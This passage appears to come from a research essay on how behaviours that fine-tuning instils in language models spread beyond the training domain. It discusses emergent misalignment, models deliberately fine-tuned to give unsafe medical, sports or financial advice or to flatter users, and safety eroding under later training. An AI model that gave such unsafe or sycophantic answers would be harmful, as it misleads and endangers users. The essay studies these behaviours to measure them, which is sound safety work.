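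Bouhsine concedes that the problem remains in deep networks and in models whose lists are normalized only after training. Language models are an intermediate case because they normalize activations during training but are trained to predict the next token, not to produce meaningful cosines between prompts. Neither the original argument nor the reply shows how far to trust cosines between activations, so that has to be tested.

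### Features that take up more room

Ordinary training can also give some features much more influence over distances than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, with one output for each feature. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the activations just before the output. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

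In such a network, two inputs that differ only in the hard feature can lie close together even though the network answers them differently. A harmful behaviour that depended on the hard feature could therefore appear on one input but not on a close neighbour. A metric dominated by the easy feature would not predict this difference.

The same bias may make distance more useful for predicting later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' activations, using labels that the two features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easier feature. As in the rescaled network, the feature that took up more room in the activations had more influence on what the classifiers learned.

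This bias has no standard correction, because it varies with the design of the network. In one set of image experiments, plain networks represented colour most strongly, while networks with shortcut connections between layers represented shape most strongly, even though colour was easier to learn in both.

### Extra tokens and paraphrases

The distance between two activations reflects every difference between them, including differences that don't affect the behaviour. This may explain why distance worked well for Li and colleagues when they compared different prompts but almost failed when they compared versions of the same prompt.

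The researchers took eight standard questions from work on emergent misalignment and made 200 versions of each by adding one or a few random tokens to the end. Each fine-tuned model answered every version 30 times, and GPT-5.4-mini scored the answers for harmfulness. Although the added tokens hardly changed what the questions meant, the average scores for a question had a spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. If this spread is the gap between the highest and lowest averages, some of it is probably chance. For example, if scores for single answers have a standard deviation of 35 points, averages of 30 answers have a standard deviation of about 6. The highest and lowest of 200 such averages would then typically differ by about 35 points, even if the tokens had no effect.

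Li and colleagues also tested paraphrases of the questions. For each question, they grouped the versions by distance from the training data and correlated distance with average harmfulness. A useful distance would give a strongly negative correlation. They compared this with a prediction fitted to the trained model's behaviour, which would have a strongly positive correlation with harmfulness if it were useful.

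| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.42 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | +0.55 |
| Gemma-3-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.75 |
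| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.33 |

The fitted prediction is

$$\hat y(x) = v\cdot\big(h(x)-\bar h\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the original model's average activation over its response to prompt $x$, and $\bar h$ is the corresponding average for the training data. Li and colleagues chose the direction $v$ so that $\hat y$ matched the fine-tuned model's harmfulness scores on their 822 test prompts as closely as possible, with a penalty for large entries in $v$. The direction can ignore changes in activation that have no bearing on harm, which distance cannot do.

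But $\hat y$ isn't a distance from the training data. It is zero at the training average, where a distance-based account would predict the most harm. If two prompts lie the same step away from the average in opposite directions, $\hat y$ gives them opposite scores, while any distance based on length gives them the same score.

The direction can be turned into something closer to a metric by taking the difference between two prompts' predictions:

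$$d_v(x,x') = |\hat y(x)-\hat y(x')|.$$

This distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but it is zero for any two prompts with equal predicted harm, even if one asks for a poem and the other for tax advice. It also brings back some of the circularity of defining distance by behaviour, because calculating $v$ requires the trained model's answers. The predictions could still have failed, though, because they were tested on different prompts from those used in the fit.

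The fitted direction is therefore better at predicting harm on new versions of a question, but it doesn't measure how far the behaviour has spread. A second behaviour would need its own direction, and distances along the two directions couldn't be compared directly because they would be on different scales.

### When transfer is stronger in one direction

Training on task A may improve task B more than training on B improves A. No metric can represent this asymmetry by itself, because distances are symmetric. The same limit applies to the asymmetric similarity judgements that Tversky found in people.

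Asymmetric transfer is common in language models. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one combination of task and language at a time, then tested them on all the others, using 11 languages and four benchmarks. Transfer was generally positive but strongly asymmetric. Some tasks and languages consistently gained from training on many others, while some gained little from any. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) tested 28 pairs of tasks in both directions and found pairs in which training on one task improved the other, but training on the second made the first worse. In some of the less certain cases, one of the two effects was smaller than half a percentage point.

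A metric can represent some of this asymmetry if each case also has a number for how easily it changes. Suppose the transfer from $a$ to $b$ is

$$G(a,b) = r_b\,s(a,b),$$

where $s$ is symmetric and $r_b$ is the receptivity of $b$. If $s = 0.5$ for two tasks with receptivities of 0.8 and 0.4, transfer is 0.4 towards the first and 0.2 towards the second. This fits the finding of Dymkiewicz and colleagues that some targets gain from many sources. It can't represent a pair in which help runs one way and harm the other, unless one receptivity is negative. A task with negative receptivity would be harmed by every task that $s$ counts as similar to it.

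Asymmetry is less of a problem when a researcher studies a single training set, because only distances from that set matter. It can mislead when the researcher compares two behaviours trained in different domains. Suppose bad medical advice spreads readily to code, but insecure code hardly spreads to medicine. A symmetric metric assigns the same distance in both directions, so the medical behaviour appears broader, though the reason might only be that answers about code are easier to change. Training both behaviours in both domains would help to separate these explanations.

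### Agreement between models

So far the model's metric looks rather arbitrary. But if models with different designs and training data gave nearly the same distances, that would be some evidence that the distances reflect something beyond one researcher's choices.

Liu and colleagues measured how similar the 66 values in their study of desirable behaviour were to one another in four base models from two families, Olmo and Qwen. For each base model, they used the same activation-based technique to calculate one table of similarities for each of two training methods. The average Spearman correlation between the tables was 0.84. It was 0.83 between tables from different families, so the high average doesn't come mainly from comparing closely related models.

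However, similarities can match closely across models without predicting transfer well. These similarities had a correlation of only about 0.45 with how training on one value affected others. The comparison also used only one method of turning activations into similarities, so it doesn't show that other layers or formulas would give similar results.

The broader claim, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, is that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but notes that there is no consensus on what models converge to. Other work from 2026 finds much weaker evidence for some kinds of convergence.

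*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can seem to agree more by chance. One popular score, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), compares two models' similarities over all pairs of inputs. Its expected value for unrelated models rises with the number of activations relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best match between any two layers, one from each model. Two models with 48 layers each have 2,304 pairs of layers that could match well by chance, compared with 144 for two models with 12 layers each.

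To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled one model's inputs so that they no longer matched the other's, then repeated the search for the best layers and recalculated the scores. They counted only agreement above a threshold set by these shuffled scores. After the correction, the growth of CKA with model size largely disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs were each other's nearest neighbours, but did not show the same agreement on how far apart those neighbours were.

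*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes two differences. Nearest-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global score that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models' *minimum spanning trees* share, where a minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. Agreement on this score also generally increased with model capacity.

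When You and colleagues required the lengths of shared links to match as well, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Their requirement gives each shared link the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the link's lengths in the two models after adjusting for overall scale. At their moderate setting, $\tau = 0.01$, a difference of only 0.7 per cent halves the weight, and a difference of 10 per cent reduces it almost to zero. The weaker agreement therefore shows that models don't share precise distances, but they could still share approximate ones.

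Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, challenge parts of both results. They find that a link from an input to its nearest neighbour is always in the spanning tree, and that these links make up about 88 per cent of the tree links that models share, so the global score mostly repeats the local one. They also find that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in CKA. For one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with language-model size kept its original sign. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

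Even substantial agreement between models can come from a shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. A high score alone therefore can't show that models have learned the same thing, though training may still teach them something in common.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can't be assessed until someone specifies what is being compared and which differences to ignore. This is much like the weak thesis about breadth. Agreement on nearest neighbours may help identify covered cases, because those are close to the training data. It is less useful for measuring reach, which depends on how distant cases are ordered. In Yang and Park's artificial world, models with almost the same pretraining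 loss generalised the same lesson to very different extents, so small differences between representations may matter a great deal.

### Choosing a metric by what it predicts

A network has many possible similarity metrics, so researchers need a way to choose among them. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, when they compared 19 vision models. Some similarity measures clearly separated trained models from untrained ones, while another was better at separating architectures. To decide which differences mattered, the researchers checked how well each measure matched similarities in the models' classifications, including their mistakes. CKA and a measure that rotates one model's activations to fit the other's did best. The measures of behaviour generally agreed with each other more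 than the measures of representation did.

A researcher can do the same for breadth by choosing the layer, token position and formula that best predict how far several known behaviours spread, then keeping them fixed when testing others. If the metric fails to predict how far the other behaviours spread, that is evidence against it. This makes the choice of metric much less arbitrary, although different training methods or kinds of behaviour may need different metrics.

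A metric based on a model's activations can predict where a behaviour will appear without showing which cases matter. For example, a network might represent a question about a painkiller dose for an adult almost identically to one about a dose for a baby. The metric would then correctly predict that bad advice about one carries over to the other. But a wrong answer about the baby could be far more dangerous, and the distance between the activations needn't reflect that difference, which depends on what happens to people who follow the advice.

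The expected harm from a behaviour is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_x w(x)\,p(x)\,c(x),$$

where $w(x)$ is how often users bring case $x$, $p(x)$ is the rate of the behaviour and $c(x)$ is how bad a typical instance would be. A model-based metric can help to estimate $p(x)$ for cases that nobody has tested. Usage data supply $w(x)$, and people have to decide $c(x)$.

Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, 1,000 are about cooking and 10 are about overdoses. One model gives bad advice on a tenth of the cooking questions, or 100 answers, and another gives bad advice on half the overdose questions, or 5 answers. If a bad answer about an overdose is 1,000 times as harmful as one about cooking, the second model does 50 times as much harm. This conclusion is the same whatever distance a metric assigns between cooking and overdoses.

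Researchers make some judgements about what matters before they measure any distance. Li and colleagues kept only the 822 prompts that had drawn a clearly harmful answer from a model told to be evil, which in effect gave the other 1,178 a weight of zero. That is sensible for studying harm, but it doesn't show which prompts the fine-tuned model treats as similar. The filter also gives every remaining prompt the same weight, whether the worst likely answer is a rude poem or a fatal dose.

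A language model can help rate the stakes when there are too many cases for people to rate by hand, but its ratings need checking against human judgements, just as researchers check automatic scores for harmfulness. Predictions of where a behaviour will appear need checking against the model's answers after training. If people think two cases have nothing in common, but training on one reliably changes the model's answers to the other, they were wrong about where the behaviour would appear, though they may still be right about how much it matters.

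## Once a metric is fixed, can strength and breadth be told apart?

Suppose a developer fixes a metric, changes the training recipe, and finds that the new model gives bad advice about home repairs less often than the old one. The behaviour may have become narrower, or the model may have learned it less well overall, in which case it also gives bad medical advice less often. Separating strength from breadth is useful only if some change in training can alter one without changing the other.

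### Three positions

The strongest argument that separating strength from breadth is ill-posed starts from how researchers measure strength. They test it on questions the model didn't see in training, so what they call strength already includes generalisation over a short distance, and someone chose the cutoff between short and long distances.

Breadth depends on the metric, but it has a definite value once the metric and cut-off are stated. A passenger's speed is similar, since it has a definite value once we choose to measure it against the train or the ground. Under a stated metric and cut-off, two models can match on the covered cases and differ on the novel ones. In a network with a fixed tangent kernel and one training example, longer training makes a behaviour stronger, but the effect on each new case stays in the same proportion to the effect on the training example.

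Researchers may also be able to do without a metric. They can choose two sets of questions, such as medicine and home repair, and measure how often a model gives bad advice on each. If two models give bad medical advice equally often but one gives bad repair advice more often, the behaviour has spread further to repairs in that model. Researchers can make this comparison without deciding how far apart the two subjects are.

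An experiment can help decide between these positions. If strength and breadth are the same quantity, no change in training should improve a model's advice about home repairs while leaving its medical advice as bad as before.

### Accuracy on the line

Researchers in image recognition met a similar question earlier. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar images with their accuracy on images from another source. Existing theory only limited the gap between the two:

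$$|\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}} - \text{acc}_{\text{new}}| \le d,$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two sets of images. If $d$ is 0.3, a model with 90 per cent accuracy on familiar images could score anything from 60 to 100 per cent on new ones. The results were far more regular than this. For several pairs of image sets, a single line predicted accuracy on the new images with an $R^2$ above 0.99.

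The line is straightest after a *probit transform*, which replaces a rate $p$ with $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. Rates of 16, 50, 84 and 97.7 per cent become −1, 0, 1 and 2. Like log-odds, the transform stretches the ends of the scale. Without it, a straight line would usually run into the limits at 0 and 100 per cent.

Changing a network's size, regularization or length of training moved it along the line, as did training it on as little as 1 per cent of the data. These models did better on new images when they did better on familiar ones.

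But a model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't always determine its accuracy on new data. Models that were 95 per cent accurate on familiar slides of breast tissue ranged from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on slides from a new hospital. Random noise added to another set of photographs also disrupted the line ($R^2 = 0.44$), whereas noise of similar size with the same statistical pattern as the photographs mostly preserved it ($R^2 = 0.93$). The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the line will hold. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data.

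### Unsafe advice in five models

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether learned behaviours follow such a line, using five models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports, then tested them in that domain and five others. This gave ten pairs in which the training and test domains differed. For sycophancy, they trained on either law or medicine and tested on four other subjects each time, which gave eight more pairs. They varied the learning rate by a factor of a million. With the largest model, they also varied the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the amount of data and the weight decay (a pull towards smaller weights).

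For each pair of domains, they fitted

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{train}}),$$

where $p_{\text{train}}$ is the rate of the behaviour on fresh questions from the training domain and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the rate in the other domain. When all the weights could change, one line described all five models fairly well. From medicine to home repair, its $R^2$ was 0.97, and it was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs in their main comparison.

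A lower learning rate or shorter training mostly moved a model to a lower point on the line, so it gave bad repair advice less often because it gave bad medical advice less often. The weight decay values tried made little difference to the slope, which varied by at most 0.13 within any domain. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, gave slopes within 0.13 of those from full training.

In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on one Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. They looked for pairs of runs in which one fitted the training data at least as well as the other but behaved clearly better on broad questions. The largest such gap in behaviour shrank as they enlarged the evaluation sample, as it would if it were mostly noise.

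If these were the only ways to change training, the view that the question is ill-posed would be fairly plausible, because breadth would be a fixed function of strength for each pair of domains and measuring it separately would add little.

### Training only the late layers

The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers. From medicine to home repair, it was 0.63 when they trained the first three and 0.37 when they trained the last three.

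Neither slope gives a rate without an intercept, so the rates of bad advice below use an invented intercept of −0.5 for both lines.

| Medicine | Probit of medical rate | Home repair, early layers (slope 0.63) | Home repair, late layers (slope 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | −1 | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 78% | 59% |

Training the early layers to raise the medical rate from 50 to 84 per cent also raises the home-repair rate from 31 to 55 per cent. Training the late layers to the same medical rate raises the home-repair rate only to 45 per cent. The two models are then equally strong, so the ten-point gap is a difference in breadth, at least towards home repairs.

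The slope doesn't measure breadth, though. In the top row, the model with the shallower slope gives more bad advice about repairs. Two straight lines with different slopes always cross, at a point that also depends on their intercepts. So if we know only that late-layer training lowers the slope, we can't tell at which strengths it makes the behaviour narrower.

Mukherjee and colleagues checked this by pairing early-layer and late-layer runs whose rates of unsafe advice in the training domain differed by at most two percentage points. The typical difference was 0.39 points, or one question in 256. In new domains, the late-layer run gave unsafe advice less often in 63 per cent of 1,450 comparisons, and the median difference was only 2 points. When both runs gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the training domain, the late-layer run gave it less often in 94 per cent of comparisons,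 and the median difference was 28 points.

So the choice of layers matters a lot for behaviours the model has learned well, and hardly at all for weak ones. The 28-point gap summarises the available runs, and about three-quarters of the matched pairs came from one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Many comparisons also share a run. Matching is imperfect because two models with equal measured rates on a few hundred questions may have slightly different true rates. But errors of a few points in strength are unlikely to produce a typical gap of 28 points in breadth.

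Late-layer slopes were lower in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Mukherjee and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. They scored its answers against reference answers, so a quirk of the judge model can't explain the pattern.

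A fixed tangent kernel would produce something similar. With one training example, it gives a straight line in log-odds, and training different layers changes the kernel and therefore the slope. But it wouldn't explain why five different models share a line. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the effect of depth as an open question. Adding an "unsafe" direction to one model's activations produced the most unsafe advice at middle layers, but the slope did not change consistently from early to late layers. The layers where researchers can most easily trigger the behaviour are therefore not simply the layers where training spreads it furthest.

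### Where the shared line fails

Some models depart from the shared line. OLMo-3-7B, for example, had a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. When the domains were swapped, OLMo's slope was 0.82. If slope measured closeness, the two domains would be closer in one direction than in the other, which no symmetric metric can represent without another number for how easily each domain changes.

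A good fit to five models also doesn't guarantee good predictions for a sixth. Mukherjee and colleagues left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the other four and used it to predict the left-out model's rates in the new domain. For unsafe advice, the median $R^2$ was 0.67, and 7 of the 50 scores were negative, meaning the left-out model's own average would have been a better prediction than the line. For sycophancy, the median was 0.94 and no score was negative.

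The predictions for the two behaviours were about equally accurate, with typical errors of 10.1 percentage points for unsafe advice and 9.9 for sycophancy. Much of the difference in $R^2$ probably comes from how much the rates varied, since the same error gives a lower $R^2$ when the rates vary less. An error of 10 points is as large as the gap between 55 and 45 per cent in the table, so a line fitted to other models can give a rough forecast for a new model but may not be precise enough to show which of two similar training runs spread a behaviour further.

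For sycophancy, the choice between training the early and the late layers made almost no difference. In both cases, the rate in a new domain was close to the rate in the training domain. One could roughly estimate how often a model flattered users about finance from how often it flattered them about law, so a separate figure for breadth would add little information.

The test questions may be partly responsible. In both sycophancy examples that Mukherjee and colleagues print, one from law and one from medicine, the user gives a first name and then states a mistaken belief after the words "I believe that". If the questions on other subjects open the same way, the tests change the topic while keeping the same type of request, and earlier experiments found that behaviour spreads easily under those conditions. Sycophancy might look narrower on questions where the user's mistake is only implied.

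### One quantity or two

The slopes depend on the probit scale, but psychologists have a test that doesn't, called *state-trace analysis*. They use it to decide whether two measurements could reflect a single underlying factor, by plotting one against the other under many conditions. If a single factor drives both measurements, and both always rise with it, the points must lie on one rising curve, apart from noise. The curve can have any shape, because only the order of the points matters.

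This standard for showing that two things are separate is hard to meet. For *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments*, Langsford, Stephens and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate some sentences for overall acceptability and others for grammar alone. People were more lenient about certain errors when judging acceptability, and somewhat more lenient about certain convoluted sentences when judging grammar. These opposite differences suggest two kinds of judgement, but the ratings as a whole were still consistent with one factor.

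For a learned behaviour, the two measurements are the rates in the two domains. On the invented lines above, an early-layer run with a medical rate of 75 per cent would have a home-repair rate of 47 per cent. A late-layer run with a medical rate of 84 per cent would have a home-repair rate of 45 per cent. The late-layer run is stronger, but the early-layer run gives more bad advice about repairs. A single factor that always raises both rates could not produce this result, because it would rank the runs in the same order in both domains.

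Mukherjee and colleagues fitted lines instead of running a state-trace test, but their matched runs suggest the same conclusion. Strong runs with almost equal rates in the training domain typically differed by 28 points elsewhere, so a single rising curve would have to be nearly vertical to pass through both. *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* notes that points may also fail to fit a rising curve because the two measurements don't both rise with the factor. That can happen in fine-tuning, as in Ren and Sutherland's experiment, where rephrasings of the trained answers became more likely at first and then less likely. This explanation seems less natural here, because early-layer and late-layer runs each follow their own rising line.

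Training can move the two rates separately, so there are two quantities to measure, whatever we call them. Someone who thinks the question is ill-posed could still say that home repair was never a new domain, so the 28 points are a difference in strength. That relabelling is allowed, because the behaviour alone doesn't determine which rate deserves which name, but "strength" would then refer to both rates.

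Whether strength and breadth can be told apart can depend on the behaviour and on how the training is changed. For unsafe advice, varying the layers gives reason to treat breadth as separate from strength, but varying the learning rate does not. For sycophancy, neither change gives reason to separate them, at least on the domains tested so far.

### The scale behind the slope

The choice of scale matters again when we compare slopes. Suppose two training methods both raise the medical rate from 50 to 84 per cent. Method X raises the home-repair rate from 10 to 20 per cent, and method Y raises it from 40 to 60. Y's rate grew by twice as many percentage points as X's. In log-odds, both grew by 0.81. Relative to their starting points, X's rate doubled while Y's rose by half. So Y spreads the behaviour faster than X, equally fast or more slowly, depending on the scale.

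*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) discusses this problem in psychology, where Geoff Loftus had explained it in 1978. If one condition has a larger effect than another but their lines don't cross, a change of scale can remove the difference, so it doesn't support firm conclusions about the underlying process. But Y's home-repair rate is higher than X's at both medical rates, and no increasing transformation can change that. Nor can one remove a crossing like that in the table, where the late-layer model gives more bad advice about repairs at 16 per cent and less at 84.

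Two reasons to prefer the probit scale are that it makes the relationship nearly straight and that its slopes are fairly stable when the judge changes. When Mukherjee and colleagues rescored the same answers under the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment, the highest rate in the training domain fell from 98 to 25 per cent. But across all three scoring methods they tried, slopes for training the whole model stayed between 0.56 and 0.70. The late-layer slopes varied more, from 0.37 to 0.55, but stayed below the early-layer slopes, which ranged from 0.63 to 0.79.

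Even on a sensible scale, a slope can have more than one cause. Miller and colleagues use a simple model in which a classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points. In the new data, the distance between the clouds' centres changes by a factor of $\alpha$ (unrelated to the intercept above) and the spread of each cloud by a factor of $\gamma$. With many dimensions, the probit of accuracy on the new data is then very nearly $\alpha/\gamma$ times the probit of accuracy on the familiar data. A slope of 0.5 could therefore mean that the centres are half as far apart or that the clouds are twice as wide. The theorem is about classification, but the same ambiguity applies to advice. A shallow slope towards home repairs might mean that less of the lesson carries over, or that questions about repairs differ more among themselves in how readily they draw bad answers.

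### What named domains leave out

Naming the domains was enough to show that early-layer and late-layer training spread unsafe advice differently. This worked because both groups of runs used the same training data and so had the same training domain. Comparing models with different training data is harder.

Image researchers use the term *effective robustness* for accuracy on new data beyond what a linear fit predicts from accuracy on familiar data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of photographs with captions. The YFCC models mostly appeared more robust when the familiar test came from ImageNet, and the ImageNet models did when it came from YFCC. A model usually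 does worse on the other collection's test than on its own, so a fit based on the other collection's test predicts too low an accuracy on new data, which makes the model appear more robust.

The same thing could happen with advice. Suppose researchers train one model on bad medical advice and another on bad sports advice, then test both on cooking. If they measure strength with medical questions, the sports model will probably seem weak, and its rate of bad cooking advice will seem high for its strength. If they used sports questions instead, the medical model would seem broader. Shi and colleagues address this by predicting from both familiar tests at once, which replaces the line with a plane. In another of their comparisons, ImageNet models scored 3.9 points higher than predicted on a new image set when the prediction used one familiar test, but only 0.6 points higher when it used two.

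People also chose the domains, and each pair has its own line. We can't use the slope from medicine to home repair to predict the result for tax advice, which has to be tested separately. A metric could help if it predicted the lines for untested pairs. But Mukherjee and colleagues didn't measure distances between their domains, so their results can't show whether closer domains have steeper slopes.

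Testing that would take care, because domains differ in more than distance. *Losing the name before the box* (2026), which examines what object detectors lose outside the vocabulary they are fine-tuned for, warns that every added domain brings a new confounding difference, and that a claim about distance needs three to five domains chosen to control for difficulty. For example, cybersecurity questions might draw fewer unsafe answers than cooking questions because cybersecurity is farther from medicine, or because the model is less able to give dangerous advice about it.

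Named domains are enough to show that two training methods differ in breadth at the same strength. Any claim about untested cases also needs a metric, and evidence that the metric is predictive.

### Strength as resistance

These comparisons have all measured strength as a rate. A behaviour's resistance to being undone can also be measured, but only against a specified disturbance. For example, training Wang and colleagues' model on secure code removed its habit of writing insecure code more fully than training it on health advice did.

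Good behaviour can also be fragile. Mukherjee and colleagues cite work in which safety declined after ordinary fine-tuning or attempts to make a model unlearn something, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that even harmless training data can weaken it somewhat. A useful claim about resistance would therefore specify the kind and amount of data, the training settings, and the rate at which the behaviour counts as undone.

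### How to state a claim about breadth

Most of the confusion in claims about breadth comes from choices that researchers make without reporting them. Five habits would remove much of it.

1. Name the cases and their weights. For a model trained on medicine, Mukherjee and colleagues had 396 test questions about home repair and 85 about social advice. They report the domains separately, but anyone who pooled the questions would give home repair almost five times the weight of social advice.
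2. Match strength before comparing breadth, and use a stretched scale when rates are high. Medical rates of 97 and 99 per cent look almost equal, but on the steeper line in the table they correspond to home-repair rates of 75 and 83 per cent. If no two runs match, plot the whole curve for each method.
3. Fix the metric before training, including the layer, the formula and any cut-off, so that the results can't influence the choice.
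4. Report a second metric, or a second reference domain when the models had different training data. If the ranking reverses, as it did for the ImageNet and YFCC models, readers need to see both results.
5. Check whether coverage is nested, meaning that one model shows the behaviour at least as often as the other in every case. If it is, no choice of metric or weights can reverse the ranking.

The late-layer runs nearly pass the last check. Among the strong matched runs, about 6 per cent of comparisons showed no reduction in unsafe advice. Even where the rate for a whole domain fell, the late-layer model may answer some individual questions worse.
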